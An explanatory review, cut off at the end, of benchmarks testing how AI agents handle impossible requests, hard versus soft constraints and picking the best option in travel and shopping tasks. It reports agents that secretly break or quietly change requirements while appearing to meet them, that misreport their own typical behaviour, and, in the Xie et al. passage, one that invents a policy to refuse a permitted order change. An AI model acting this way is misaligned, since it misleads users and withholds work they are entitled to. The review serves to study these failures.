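Liu and colleagues test agents for both kinds of error, going ahead wrongly and refusing needlessly. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool, that makes it wrong to go ahead with one of them. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in one version and refuses or asks for clarification in the other, so always refusing scores zero and deciding at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right on 59.5% of the pairs,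 and 13 models scored below 50%.

These scores are much lower than the refusal rates for travel requests, partly because the tasks cover eight reasons to stop, from ambiguous wording to high-stakes actions. Some of those reasons appear only after the agent has started work. An agent that is good at refusing impossible trips may therefore not be as good at stopping in other situations where it should.

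### Why the scores differ from FTF-Bench

The four leading models on FTF-Bench, Ju and colleagues' screenshot benchmark, correctly refused 78.6% to 84.1% of impossible requests. FTF-Bench tested older models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they had to read the options from an image, so GPT-5.6's 97% doesn't show that agents have since become much better at refusing.

The impossible requests also differ. In FTF-Bench, every option fails only one or two requirements, so the model has to notice what is wrong with each of several near misses. In TREK, the agent can often tell that a request is impossible by searching for one hotel or flight, and the impossible budgets are always at least 8% too low.

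Other differences make the travel requests in *TREK* harder than FTF-Bench. The agent has to find the options itself and name the right cause, while a model in FTF-Bench sees all the options at once and only has to reply that nothing qualifies. Llama 4 models still scored higher on the travel requests (62%) than on FTF-Bench (37%). That suggests the travel requests are easier overall, but the two tests may have used different versions of Llama 4.

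### Should unstated needs count as requirements?

GPT-5.6 failed to meet the traveller's unstated needs on 53.7% of the trips that had any. Its next most common fault, leaving too little time between activities, affected 13.3%. Failing to meet unstated needs was one of the two most common faults for all 15 models, with rates of up to 91.2%.

The requests name one or more of 13 types of traveller, such as "with pets" or "business travelers", but don't list their needs. The benchmark assigns each type a list of facilities. For example, a hotel for someone with pets should have pet-friendly rooms, pet beds, a rest area for pets or durable flooring. One item from the list is usually enough, but the agent has to find a suitable hotel and attraction in every city, and often a suitable car.

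Some of these needs are clearly hard requirements. A wheelchair user cannot stay in a hotel they cannot enter. Others are soft preferences under the definition used here. A couple might enjoy a jacuzzi, and a photographer might like a room with a view, but few would cancel a trip because the hotel had neither. The agent's instructions are inconsistent about this difference. They label the description of the traveller a "REQUIREMENT", but also say that a hotel that ignores it "is a worse answer than one that matches it", which describes a preference.

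The scoring is too strict about some preferences and too lenient about some requirements. A five-star hotel doesn't pass for a luxury traveller if it has no spa, gym, bar or premium bedding, but a hotel whose only accessible feature is Braille signage passes for a disabled traveller, even one who uses a wheelchair. *TREK* acknowledges that no survey supports its exact lists of facilities, and that its designers chose facilities a program could check.

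If all these unstated needs were counted as preferences, GPT-5.6's share of fully correct plans could rise from 46.2% to as much as 86.3%, the share of trips on which it made no errors in opening hours or travel times. Kimi-K2.5, the next best model, could reach at most 44.8%, because more than half of its trips had such errors. For GPT-5.6, then, whether unstated needs are the main obstacle depends on how one classifies them, but most of the other models would still struggle with basic scheduling.

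### When the user would accept something else

The travel benchmark forbids the agent from asking the traveller questions, so the agent can't find out whether a requirement is negotiable. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can ask. They help simulated users find social services, such as food assistance or housing, in a database of 3,971 real services in Indiana. In half of the 240 conversations, no service meets all of the user's initial conditions.

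Suppose someone needs a food pantry on Thursday evening and has only a photo ID, and the search finds nothing. The agent should ask whether another time, place or way of making contact would work, because the user will mention that Friday is also possible only if asked. The agent must then change the day and keep everything else. If it also ignores the fact that the user has only a photo ID, it may send them to a pantry that asks for proof of income and turns them away.

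The table compares conversations in which the first conditions match a service with those in which the user has to relax one.

| Model | Right service chosen (%), direct match → fallback | Right search conditions (%), direct match → fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 82.50 → 52.50 | 49.17 → 24.17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.33 → 35.83 | 54.17 → 19.17 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.00 → 38.33 | 40.83 → 6.67 |
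| GPT-5.4 | 72.50 → 55.83 | 49.17 → 28.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.83 → 30.00 | 53.33 → 15.83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.17 → 45.00 | 31.67 → 18.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.17 → 45.83 | 41.67 → 18.33 |

Every model did much worse when no option met every requirement, even though the instructions told it to ask about alternatives and keep the other conditions. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped when a search returned nothing, widened the search too far, or dropped earlier conditions when they tried again.

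The eight-turn limit on conversations may have caused some of the failures. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged more than seven turns when they had to fall back. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the largest drop in correct choices, averaged fewer than five, so it usually had turns left to ask more questions.

Models chose the right service more often than they entered the right search conditions, because a search that leaves out some conditions can still return the right service. These correct choices are partly luck, since the same search in a larger database would return more services that the user could not use.

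### What agents do without a rule for refusing

Many everyday requests come with no instructions about what to do if they prove impossible. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with three attempts at each. A model judge sorted the responses to conflicting requirements into four groups:

- The agent explains that the request is impossible and offers no alternative.
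- It explains the conflict and offers an alternative.
- It quietly switches to a version of the request that is possible.
- It presents an answer that appears to meet the request but secretly breaks or changes a requirement.

Song and colleagues also asked 14 of the models which response was typical of them. In all 140 answers, the models said they typically give an explanation and offer an alternative. In the recorded tasks, they gave both in an average of 42.8% of cases where requirements conflicted.

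| Model | Explained the conflict and offered an alternative (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 43.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.1 |

The remaining cases include plain refusals, so not all of them are dishonest. But Song and colleagues report that the Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often changed or broke requirements without making this clear. They show the split between quiet changes and false claims only in charts.

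The percentages are also less certain than the refusal rates for travel requests. No program had proved that these requests were impossible, so the judge had to assess whether each one was before classifying the response. The judge matched the majority of human annotators on about 84% of labels, but that figure covers all 23 kinds of behaviour in the study.

Three models appear in both studies, and all three did better when they had a rule for refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version used in *TREK*, correctly refused 97% of impossible trips but openly offered an alternative in only 70% of everyday conflicts. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 84% and 29% on the same two measures, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 76% and 9%. The tasks and scoring differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that some agents can recognize an impossible request and still not mention it unless instructed to. A developer could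 test this by giving an agent the same impossible requests with and without a rule for refusing. Asking the model how it would behave is less reliable, because GPT-OSS-120B described itself as an agent that explains conflicts and offers alternatives, even though it rarely offered them openly in the everyday conflicts.

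## Do agents choose the best of the acceptable options?

Agents are much better at finding an acceptable option than at finding the best one. In *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), models planned trips to US national parks for users who had stated what they wanted most, such as the lowest price. The models generally met every hard requirement on 70% to 90% of the trips, but their plans ranked among the best available on only 20% to 60%.

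A test that checks only hard requirements would miss this weakness, because an agent that books a $600 room when an equally suitable one costs $450 still meets every requirement.

### How COMPASS finds the best plan

COMPASS, a benchmark by researchers at Apple and four American universities, has 281 tasks covering 20 parks. In 142 of them, the agent books only a hotel, and in 69 it books a hotel and flights. In the other 70, it also needs a permit or guided tour, whose dates limit the rest of the trip. The agent has 18 tools and can search more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers. GPT-5 plays the user, who reveals some of the hard requirements only as the conversation goes on.

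The tasks use two kinds of preference. In 154 tasks, the user wants the best value of a single number, usually the lowest price but sometimes the highest review score or the shortest distance to the park. In the other 127, the user has a wish list, usually of eight features. The wishes count equally, so the best plan is the one that includes the most of them.

A program finds the best plan by checking every combination in the database. For example, one user wants six nights near Death Valley any time in August, for no more than $1,400. The program lists all 25 possible date ranges and finds the rooms that pass the other filters, such as air conditioning. It calculates the total price of each stay by dividing the number of guests by the room's capacity, rounding up to get the number of rooms, and multiplying by the nightly price and the number of nights. It then discards the stays that are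 over budget and ranks the rest. The cheapest of the 51 acceptable stays costs $177.10 a night, or $1,062.60 in total.

The table shows this task and three others.

| Trip | Budget | Preference | Acceptable options | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death Valley, hotel | $1,400 | Lowest price | 51 | $1,062.60 |
| Grand Teton, hotel | $5,500 | Most of 8 features | 103 | 6 features |
| Yosemite, hotel and flights | $1,500 | Lowest total price | 1,800 | $1,160.50 |
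| Arches, hotel, flights and tour | $6,000 | Most of 7 features | 19,589 | 5 features |

The acceptable rate, which Qin and colleagues also call the feasibility rate, is the share of tasks for which the agent's final plan is in the feasible set. The optimality rate is the share for which the plan is in the top 5%, 10% or 20% of that set. Both rates cover all tasks, so an infeasible plan lowers both. WorldTravel's measure of soft constraints, by contrast, leaves out infeasible plans.

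### How large is the gap?

Qin and colleagues describe a gap of about 20 points between the two rates, but its size depends on how strictly one defines "best", as Claude Sonnet 4's average results over their five runs of the benchmark show.

| Standard | Share of all tasks | Gap from the acceptable rate | Share of acceptable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 67.9% | | 100% |
| In the top 20% | 52.6% | 15 points | 77% |
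| In the top 10% | 40.5% | 27 points | 60% |
| In the top 5% | 33.7% | 34 points | 50% |

The last column, calculated from the averages, shows that half of Claude Sonnet 4's acceptable plans were in the top 5%, compared with about one in 20 for an agent that picked acceptable plans at random. So Claude did far more than return the first plan that met the requirements, although it still missed many better ones.

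A plan's rank also doesn't show how much the user overspent. For Death Valley, the most expensive acceptable stay can cost at most $337 more than the cheapest, and a stay just outside the top 5% might cost only a few dollars more. Reporting the average overspend as well would show whether agents usually overspend by a little or a lot.

Part of the gap may arise because the feedback agents receive helps them more with the acceptable rate than with the optimality rate. Half of the simulated users point out broken hard requirements, so the agent can correct them, but none comment on whether the plan is the best one. This is fairly realistic, because a traveller can see that a hotel is over budget but cannot see a cheaper hotel that the agent never mentioned.

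Some users ask the agent to check its answer without saying what is wrong with it. The table shows the percentage of plans in the top 5% for these users and for those who trust the agent.

| Model | Questioning users | Trusting users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.1 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.3 | 16.7 |
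| Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 15.3 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Only about a fifth of users question the agent, so the comparison could miss a ten-point improvement, but there is no evidence here that asking "are you sure?" is enough to produce a better plan.

### What makes the best plan harder to find

Agents performed much worse when they had to book flights as well as a hotel, or flights and a permit. The open Qwen models often failed to find any acceptable plan for these trips. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 still met the hard requirements on most trips with flights, but they chose worse plans. A hotel and a flight can each be a good choice but make a poor combination, because the cheapest flight may leave on a day when rooms are expensive.

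The scoring may exaggerate this decline. If an agent recommends several hotels in a hotel-only task, Qin and colleagues score only the best one, but for longer trips the agent must give a single plan. Scoring only the first hotel recommended would make the comparison fairer.

Every task has at least five hard requirements, covering the place, dates, number of travellers, room capacity and budget, and most have seven or eight. GPT-5 and the Claude models still met them reliably when there were eight or more, but most other models did much worse with more than seven.

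The stronger agents rarely had trouble using the tools. The Claude models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors in 0.1% to 1.6% of their calls, compared with 12% for Qwen3-8B.

### Two ways to miss a cheaper trip

Qin and colleagues also played the user and asked two agents to explain how they searched. The user wanted the "absolute cheapest" flight and hotel for a five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August 2025, for no more than $2,200.

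A five-day trip can start on any of 27 days in August. Claude Sonnet 4 checked only two, 5 and 12 August, and gave no reason for choosing them. Both were Tuesdays, so it may have avoided some of the expensive weekend nights, but it had no prices from the second half of the month to compare. It also booked a hotel for dates that did not match the flights, so its plan was not acceptable.

GPT-5 looked up which dates fell on weekdays, then sampled departures from Tuesday to Friday in early, middle and late August. Midweek trips are cheaper on average in the database, so this was a sensible way to reduce the number of searches. It could still miss the cheapest trip, because a particular weekend could be unusually cheap.

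Both agents narrowed their searches with optional filters, and a filter the user never asked for can hide a cheaper trip. The hotel search tool can show only rooms with free cancellation. Suppose an agent turns this filter on unasked, and a room costs $150 a night without free cancellation and $170 with it. If the agent books the $170 room, the user pays $80 more over four nights. This is a form of over-constraining, but it happens in the search settings and not in the agent's account of the request. The plan still meets every hard requirement, and the user has no reason to suspect that a cheaper offer exists. A developer would have to read the search log to find the cause.

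The Yellowstone case covers only one conversation with each agent, so it does not show how often agents check too few dates.

### Limits of the test

The simulated users are a source of error in COMPASS. Human annotators read 198 of their messages from 45 conversations and found invented facts in about 12 (6.1%), so up to a quarter of the conversations may have been affected. If a user invents a requirement and the agent obeys it, the program may mark a sensible plan as a poor choice. When GPT-5 was the agent, it also played the user, which might have made the user easier for it to understand.

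Qin and colleagues gave the users nine conversational styles, from very polite to aggressive, and concluded that GPT-5 was the most consistent across them. Its optimality rate varied by 12.85% of its average, compared with 43.12% for Qwen3-8B. But if the styles are equally common, each covers only about 31 tasks, and chance alone would produce variation of roughly 16% for GPT-5 and 43% for Qwen3-8B. So the results don't show that style affected either model.

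The number of tasks behind some figures is also unclear. In three of the five repeat runs, Claude Sonnet 4's acceptable rate was 68.80%, which no whole number of tasks out of 281 can produce. Those runs may have used a different set of tasks, or the rate may be an average across groups.

Most of the models date from 2025, but newer ones show the same gap. The benchmark in *AlgoWorlds* (2026) requires agents to gather information with tools and find the single best solution. No agent succeeded more than 40% of the time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) uses tasks from operations research, the study of planning and allocating resources efficiently. The best agent passed 35.51% of the tasks, and agents often submitted solutions that obeyed the rules but were not good enough to pass.

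### Enough information, wrong choice

Qin and colleagues identify too little searching as the main cause of the gap, because models that found more offers also tended to choose better plans. But in their results, more searching did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 distinct searches, and its optimality rate fell on tasks where it did, though those tasks may have been harder. When the same model could write programs to run the searches, it often made more than 30 and still chose well. The share of its plans in the top 10% rose from 57% to 66%. A program can sort hundreds of offers by price, while a model that reads them one by one may overlook the cheapest.

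*AlgoWorlds* separates poor choices from missing information by counting only attempts in which the agent had gathered enough information to find the best solution. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a worse but feasible solution in 59.8% of these attempts, found the best one in 29.2%, and failed in some other way in the remaining 11%.

*Agentic Commerce World* includes a small example of the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 first searched with optional filters for same-day delivery and pickup, but found nothing. It dropped pickup and still found nothing, so it dropped same-day delivery too, following the order its instructions required. It then found two suitable products and bought the cheaper one, despite an instruction to put quality first.

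| | Price | Quality score | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A, bought by the agent | $91 | 82 | 24 months |
| Item B, the right choice | $108 | 96 | 24 months |

Item B was $32 under the $140 limit, so an agent had no reason to reject it on price. Item A offers slightly more quality per dollar, and an agent that weighed quality against price might prefer it, but the instruction to put quality first ruled out that trade.

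The scoring rubric shows where the agent went wrong.

| Check | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The product meets the hard requirements | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| The agent dropped the optional filters in the right order | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| The agent recorded both final candidates | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| The agent chose the higher quality | 0.286 | 0 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The shop accepted the order and the payment went through, so the agent would get full marks on a test that checked only for a completed purchase within the limits.

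The benchmark has 200 tasks in small simulated markets and 60 that use a catalogue of 785,022 listings. The agent acts as a buyer in some tasks and as a seller in others. For the catalogue tasks, a program checks the agent's answer against every matching product, including those the agent never viewed. In one task, the buyer wants the cheapest in-stock retinol product for no more than $8, and only four listings qualify.

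The table gives average scores for all ten models. The last two columns cover tasks about preferences in the small markets, and tasks in the large catalogue that test whether models put hard requirements before soft preferences.

| Model | Small markets | Large catalogue | Preferences, small markets | Hard over soft, large catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
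| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85.0 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.7 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.0 | 87.1 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.2 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 89.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 73.0 | 60.6 | 97.7 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.3 | 56.1 | 80.0 | 13.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 67.8 | 83.6 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.9 | 79.7 | 68.7 | 73.3 |

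These averages include partial credit, so a score of 78% does not mean the agent succeeded on 78% of tasks. In the small markets, 1,139 of the 2,000 attempts (57%) earned full credit. The last column needs particular caution because each figure probably rests on about three tasks. The large catalogue has only 12 preference tasks, divided among four skills.

Of the 861 small-market attempts that did not earn full credit, 803 had one main cause. *Agentic Commerce World* attributes 159 of those, about a fifth, to the agent's choice and 314 to missing or incorrect evidence. The "choice" category includes choices that broke a limit as well as choices of inferior products, so it doesn't show how often agents met every hard requirement and then chose badly.

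### When the user has not said what "best" means

All these tests include instructions for ranking the acceptable options. Without such instructions, the agent's own preferences determine which option the user gets. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured those preferences by having 28 models choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks based on 179 real properties.

In one task, a three-star hotel with a review score of 8.0 costs $148 a night, and a four-star hotel with a score of 8.2 costs $281. GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper hotel, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose the more expensive one. Neither choice is wrong, since the user expressed no preference. Across the same set of two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

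Kireyev ran each task twice, changing the order of the hotels, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each attribute influenced the choice. At a price of about $250 a night, GPT-5.4 chose as if one extra point in the review score were worth $107. The figure was $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. The amounts depended on how the prompt presented the hotels, but the models ranked the same way each time. A company that switched to a smaller model to save money might therefore start booking more expensive rooms for its customers.

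Five of the models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly ignored the hotels' attributes. They picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, so a booking site could control what they bought by reordering its list.

### Is a good-enough option a failure?

People often stop searching when they find a suitable option, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This can be sensible. As *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the idea, an agent with limited resources cannot work out the best option, so it stops once it finds one that is good enough.

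An agent should search again only if it expects to save more than the search costs. Suppose it has found a trip for $1,160, and one more search is equally likely to find a trip for $1,060 or $1,260. The agent can keep the first trip if the new one costs more, so the search saves $100 half the time, or $50 on average. That makes it worthwhile if it costs the user $20 in time and fees. The search would break even if the first trip were $1,100. If the first trip were $1,090, the search would save only $15 on average, and the agent should stop.

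*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves the same condition for an agent deciding whether to make one more tool call before it stops. The call is worthwhile if *V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ ≥ λ*c*, where *V*ₜ is the expected value of stopping now, *V*ₜ₊₁ is the expected value after the call, *c* is the cost of the call and λ is the weight of cost relative to value.

Options often differ in what exploring them might reveal. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) describes a rule for this case that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. Each unexplored option has a break-even value, like the $1,100 above. The searcher should explore the option with the best break-even value first, and stop when the best option found so far beats the break-even value of every option still unexplored.

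By this standard, the agent failed when it checked only two dates for the Yellowstone trip. The user asked for the cheapest trip, COMPASS doesn't penalize searches, and 25 start dates remained. A traveller who needs a room tonight might reasonably prefer a quick answer to a slightly lower price, and a benchmark for such requests should weigh the time spent searching against the savings before it marks the agent down. In either case, the agent should tell the user how much it searched, for example by calling its result "the cheapest of the two dates I checked". Calling it "the cheapest trip in August" would be dishonest.

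Agents often stop without making any such calculation. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where agents buy services from businesses, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it 100% of the time in some conditions. The user is no worse off if the later proposals are no better, but an agent that doesn't wait for them can't compare them.

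Telling an agent about costs may not be enough to change this. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied when question-answering agents stop searching, mostly with small open models. Agents told the cost of each search, or given an explicit rule for stopping, still did not reliably base the decision to stop on what their searches had returned. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer without evidence, it stopped earlier, but often at the wrong time. On questions where the search tool failed three times and then recovered, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

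## What happens when requirements are unstated, changed or spread over several sources?

Agents miss more requirements when they have to look them up or ask for them. In a shopping benchmark, GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the customer's request, but only about 70% of those in their saved profile or that it could learn only by asking. Agents also lose track of requirements that change during a conversation. When rules come from several sources, even the best models follow all of them on fewer than half of tasks.

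A request such as "a non-smoking room for two, with breakfast if possible" is easy to handle because one person states all the conditions in one place, the wording shows which are binding, and none of them changes. Real requests often lack at least one of these advantages. The traveller may have saved "non-smoking" in a profile months ago, add a third guest halfway through the conversation, or have an employer with its own travel rules.

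### Requirements the agent has to collect

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) divides a shopper's requirements among three sources. On average, each of its 662 tasks has six requirements in the request, two in a profile that the agent can open with a tool, and two that the shopper reveals only in answer to a suitable question. The agent searches 3.7 million real Amazon products, using up to 100 tool calls and ten questions, and must recommend exactly one product. It gets credit only if it recommends the product the task was built around or another that meets every requirement.

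In one task, the shopper wants a wireless charger.

| Source | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|
| Request | It rests on a desk, has an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector" (micro USB), and has reviews saying that it charges a phone standing up or lying down |
| Profile | It works with smartphones and is black |
| Answers to questions | It has an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and a USB connection |

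GPT-5.4 opened the profile, then asked five questions. Two were about the connector, one was about the shape, and one was whether black was mandatory or only preferred. The shopper is a script that recognizes keywords, and it had no answer to these four. The fifth question was about the reviews, and the script replied with the minimum star rating, probably because "reviews" is one of its keywords. The agent never learned about the USB requirement, but the charger it found met that requirement anyway.

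The script usually works better than this. Du and colleagues checked 651 well-aimed questions, and only 24 (3.7%) failed to get the intended answer.

The table gives the percentage of tasks with a correct product, the percentage of requirements from each source that were met, and the average number of questions per task.

| Model | Correct product | From the request | From the profile | From questions | Questions asked |
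|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0 | 88.1 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 2.0 |

Almost every model opened the profile, so the agents had usually seen the profile requirements they failed to meet. Du and colleagues conclude that the agents have difficulty using the information. Poor product search could produce the same pattern, because an agent that cannot find a product meeting all ten requirements may settle for one that fits the request. Putting all ten in the request would show how much of the loss comes from scattering them.

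### Searching can replace asking

Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions in at most a fifth of the tasks and GPT-5.4 asked in all of them, yet the two models met almost the same share of the requirements that an agent could learn only by asking. Claude failed to finish 15% of its tasks, and these seem to have been scored as meeting none of those requirements. If so, Claude met about 81% of such requirements in the tasks it finished, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4.

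Claude could do this because the product behind each task also meets the hidden requirements, so an agent that finds that product from the request alone gets credit for requirements it never learned about. Requests often contain details that make the product easier to find. The charger request, for example, specifies an operating system called "2-COIN", a strange catalogue entry that few other products are likely to have. The share of hidden requirements met is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent asks questions.

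Having more requirements didn't make these tasks harder. The seven models averaged 35% on tasks with eight or nine requirements and 43% on those with eleven or more. Extra constraints made WorldTravel's schedules harder, but an extra product detail can make a search easier. Indirect wording, such as the "trapezoidal" connector, did make the tasks harder. Average accuracy fell from 52% on tasks with at most one such clue to 27% on those with three or more.

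The benchmark does not test whether agents rank hard requirements above soft preferences. The profile lists black under "color_preference", but a charger in any other colour fails. GPT-5.4 asked about this and got no useful answer. It had been told that the product must satisfy every requirement, so an agent loses nothing by treating all preferences as binding. *TREK* raises a similar doubt, because it fails hotels for lacking facilities that the traveller never requested.

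### When the user changes a requirement

A changed requirement can bring back a candidate as well as remove one. Suppose the traveller in the original hotel example adds a third guest. Rooms A and B are now too small, so the agent should book Room C, which was previously the worst of the acceptable rooms. If the third guest then drops out, Room A is the best choice again, and an agent that had permanently ruled it out would book the wrong room. An agent can recheck its shortlist when a requirement gets stricter, but it may need a new search when one is relaxed.

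*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conversations of up to 30 replies, using a catalogue of 3.28 million products. Kimi-K2.6 simulates the customers, whose profiles separate hard, soft and negotiable constraints. In one conversation, a customer with a small flat asks for "something useful for my kitchen". The customer then reveals how little space they have, rejects an appliance as too large, changes the budget and asks for a set of products that work together. After the budget changes, the agent has to recheck the whole set, including any accessory it chose for an appliance that is now too expensive.

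GPT-5.5 graded the conversations on several skills, from 0 to 2.

| Model | Understanding the latest message | Remembering requirements | Updating requirements | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.62 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.45 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.42 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 53% |
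| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 38% |

Every model was better at understanding the latest message than at remembering earlier requirements, and updating requirements was harder still. The grades for updating seem reliable, since they matched human annotators' grades in 96% of a sample of 150 conversations.

The evidence that changes to requirements cause conversations to fail is weaker. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 63% of conversations in which the customer only refined a constraint and 55% of those in which the customer changed one. With about 100 conversations of each kind, chance could easily produce that difference. The scores also combine hard and soft constraints, so they don't show whether agents are more careful with a budget than with a favourite colour.

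Much of the trouble seems to come from memory. Yang and colleagues built an agent that keeps an explicit record of current requirements and rejected products. When they removed the record-keeping part, the agent's score for updating fell from 1.34 to 0.87, a larger drop than removing any of its other three parts caused. An agent that recommends an appliance that exceeds the new budget may therefore have forgotten the change, rather than knowingly ranked a preference above the budget.

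### Preferences that no option can meet

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios in which GPT-5.1 plays a user who gradually reveals preferences. These preferences fall into four types. In one scenario, a shopper with lactose intolerance and gluten sensitivity wants a protein powder for no more than $45.

| Type | Example | How the agent can learn about it | Credit |
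|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Dairy-free | By asking | 1 if met, 0 if not |
| Soft | Non-GMO | By asking, though the user admits to being flexible only if the agent has trouble finding it | 1 if met, 0.4 if not |
| Unachievable | Strawberry, or vanilla if there is no strawberry | By asking, then reporting that strawberry is unavailable | 1 for vanilla |
| Triggered | A pack of 19 servings | By mentioning or showing such a pack | 1 if met, 0 if not |

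Triggered preferences are wishes that people form only when they see an option. Asking "What size would you like?" does not reveal the triggered preference in the table, because the shopper has not yet thought of it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models tested, but it satisfied every preference in only 26% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. Its average credit for each type was:

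| | Hard | Soft | Unachievable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Travel | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The soft scores look better than the hard ones partly because an unmet soft preference still earns credit, between 0.3 and 0.7 in the travel scenarios. If that credit averages 0.5, Claude met about 86% of the soft preferences, compared with 88% of the hard ones. There is little sign here that Claude put hard requirements first. It rarely had to choose between them, because each list of travel options included one that met every preference, if fallbacks such as vanilla count as meeting a preference.

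The average credit can also be higher for an unacceptable product than for an acceptable one. Suppose a shopper can't have dairy. A powder that contains dairy but meets the shopper's five other preferences scores 5 out of 6, or 0.83. A vanilla powder that is free of dairy and gluten and within budget, but isn't non-GMO and comes in the wrong size, scores 0.73, even though it is the one the shopper could drink.

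Triggered preferences were the hardest type in the shopping scenarios, but in the travel scenarios three of the five models scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences. *ACCORD* nonetheless describes triggered preferences as the hardest type in both domains. The simulated user caused some of the failures. Checks of its replies found that it revealed a triggered preference only about three-quarters of the times it should have. COMPASS had a similar weakness, since its simulated users sometimes invented facts.

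Making agents ask more questions did not solve the problem. In one version of the test, the agent had to declare before each step whether it was uncertain about the user's preferences and, if it was, message the user. Claude sent an average of 7.5 messages per travel scenario, up from 4.5, but its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. Llama 3.1 70B's completion rate on the travel scenarios fell from 96% to 23% under this rule because it used up its turns asking questions.

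### Conditions the user never set

Agents sometimes invent a constraint and then refuse a request they could have carried out. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, found such cases through an automated search for styles of customer behaviour that make an agent fail. The customer may be vague or mention needs one at a time, but the task must remain possible. GPT-5.4's scores fell in all 12 settings tested, for example from 82% to 56% in telecom support and from 78% to 72% in retail. Human reviewers checked 150 of its failures and found that the customer had behaved fairly in 148.

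In one retail conversation, a customer wanted to send a laptop order to a different address, swap the laptop for another model and exchange a watch from a separate order. The customer made these requests one at a time, but the agent had all the details before it acted, and the customer approved its full summary. The agent then wrongly said that company policy allowed only one change to an order, so it could not change both the address and the laptop. The policy limited only changes to the items. The customer chose the new address, and the agent never changed the laptop. With an ordinary simulated customer, the agent made all three changes.

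This has the same effect as over-constraining, but the mistake was about the company's rules, not what the customer wanted, so a perfect list of the customer's requirements would not have prevented it.

Xie and colleagues also describe agents that abandon conditional requests. Suppose a traveller says, "Book Room B, but only if I can cancel for free until Friday." The condition is a hard requirement that the agent can check by reading the cancellation terms. An agent with this fault doesn't check them and treats the condition as a reason not to book.

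It isn't clear how common either mistake is, since the 139 pairs of conversations in the analysis were chosen because GPT-5.4 succeeded with the ordinary customer and failed with the difficult one.

### Rules from several sources

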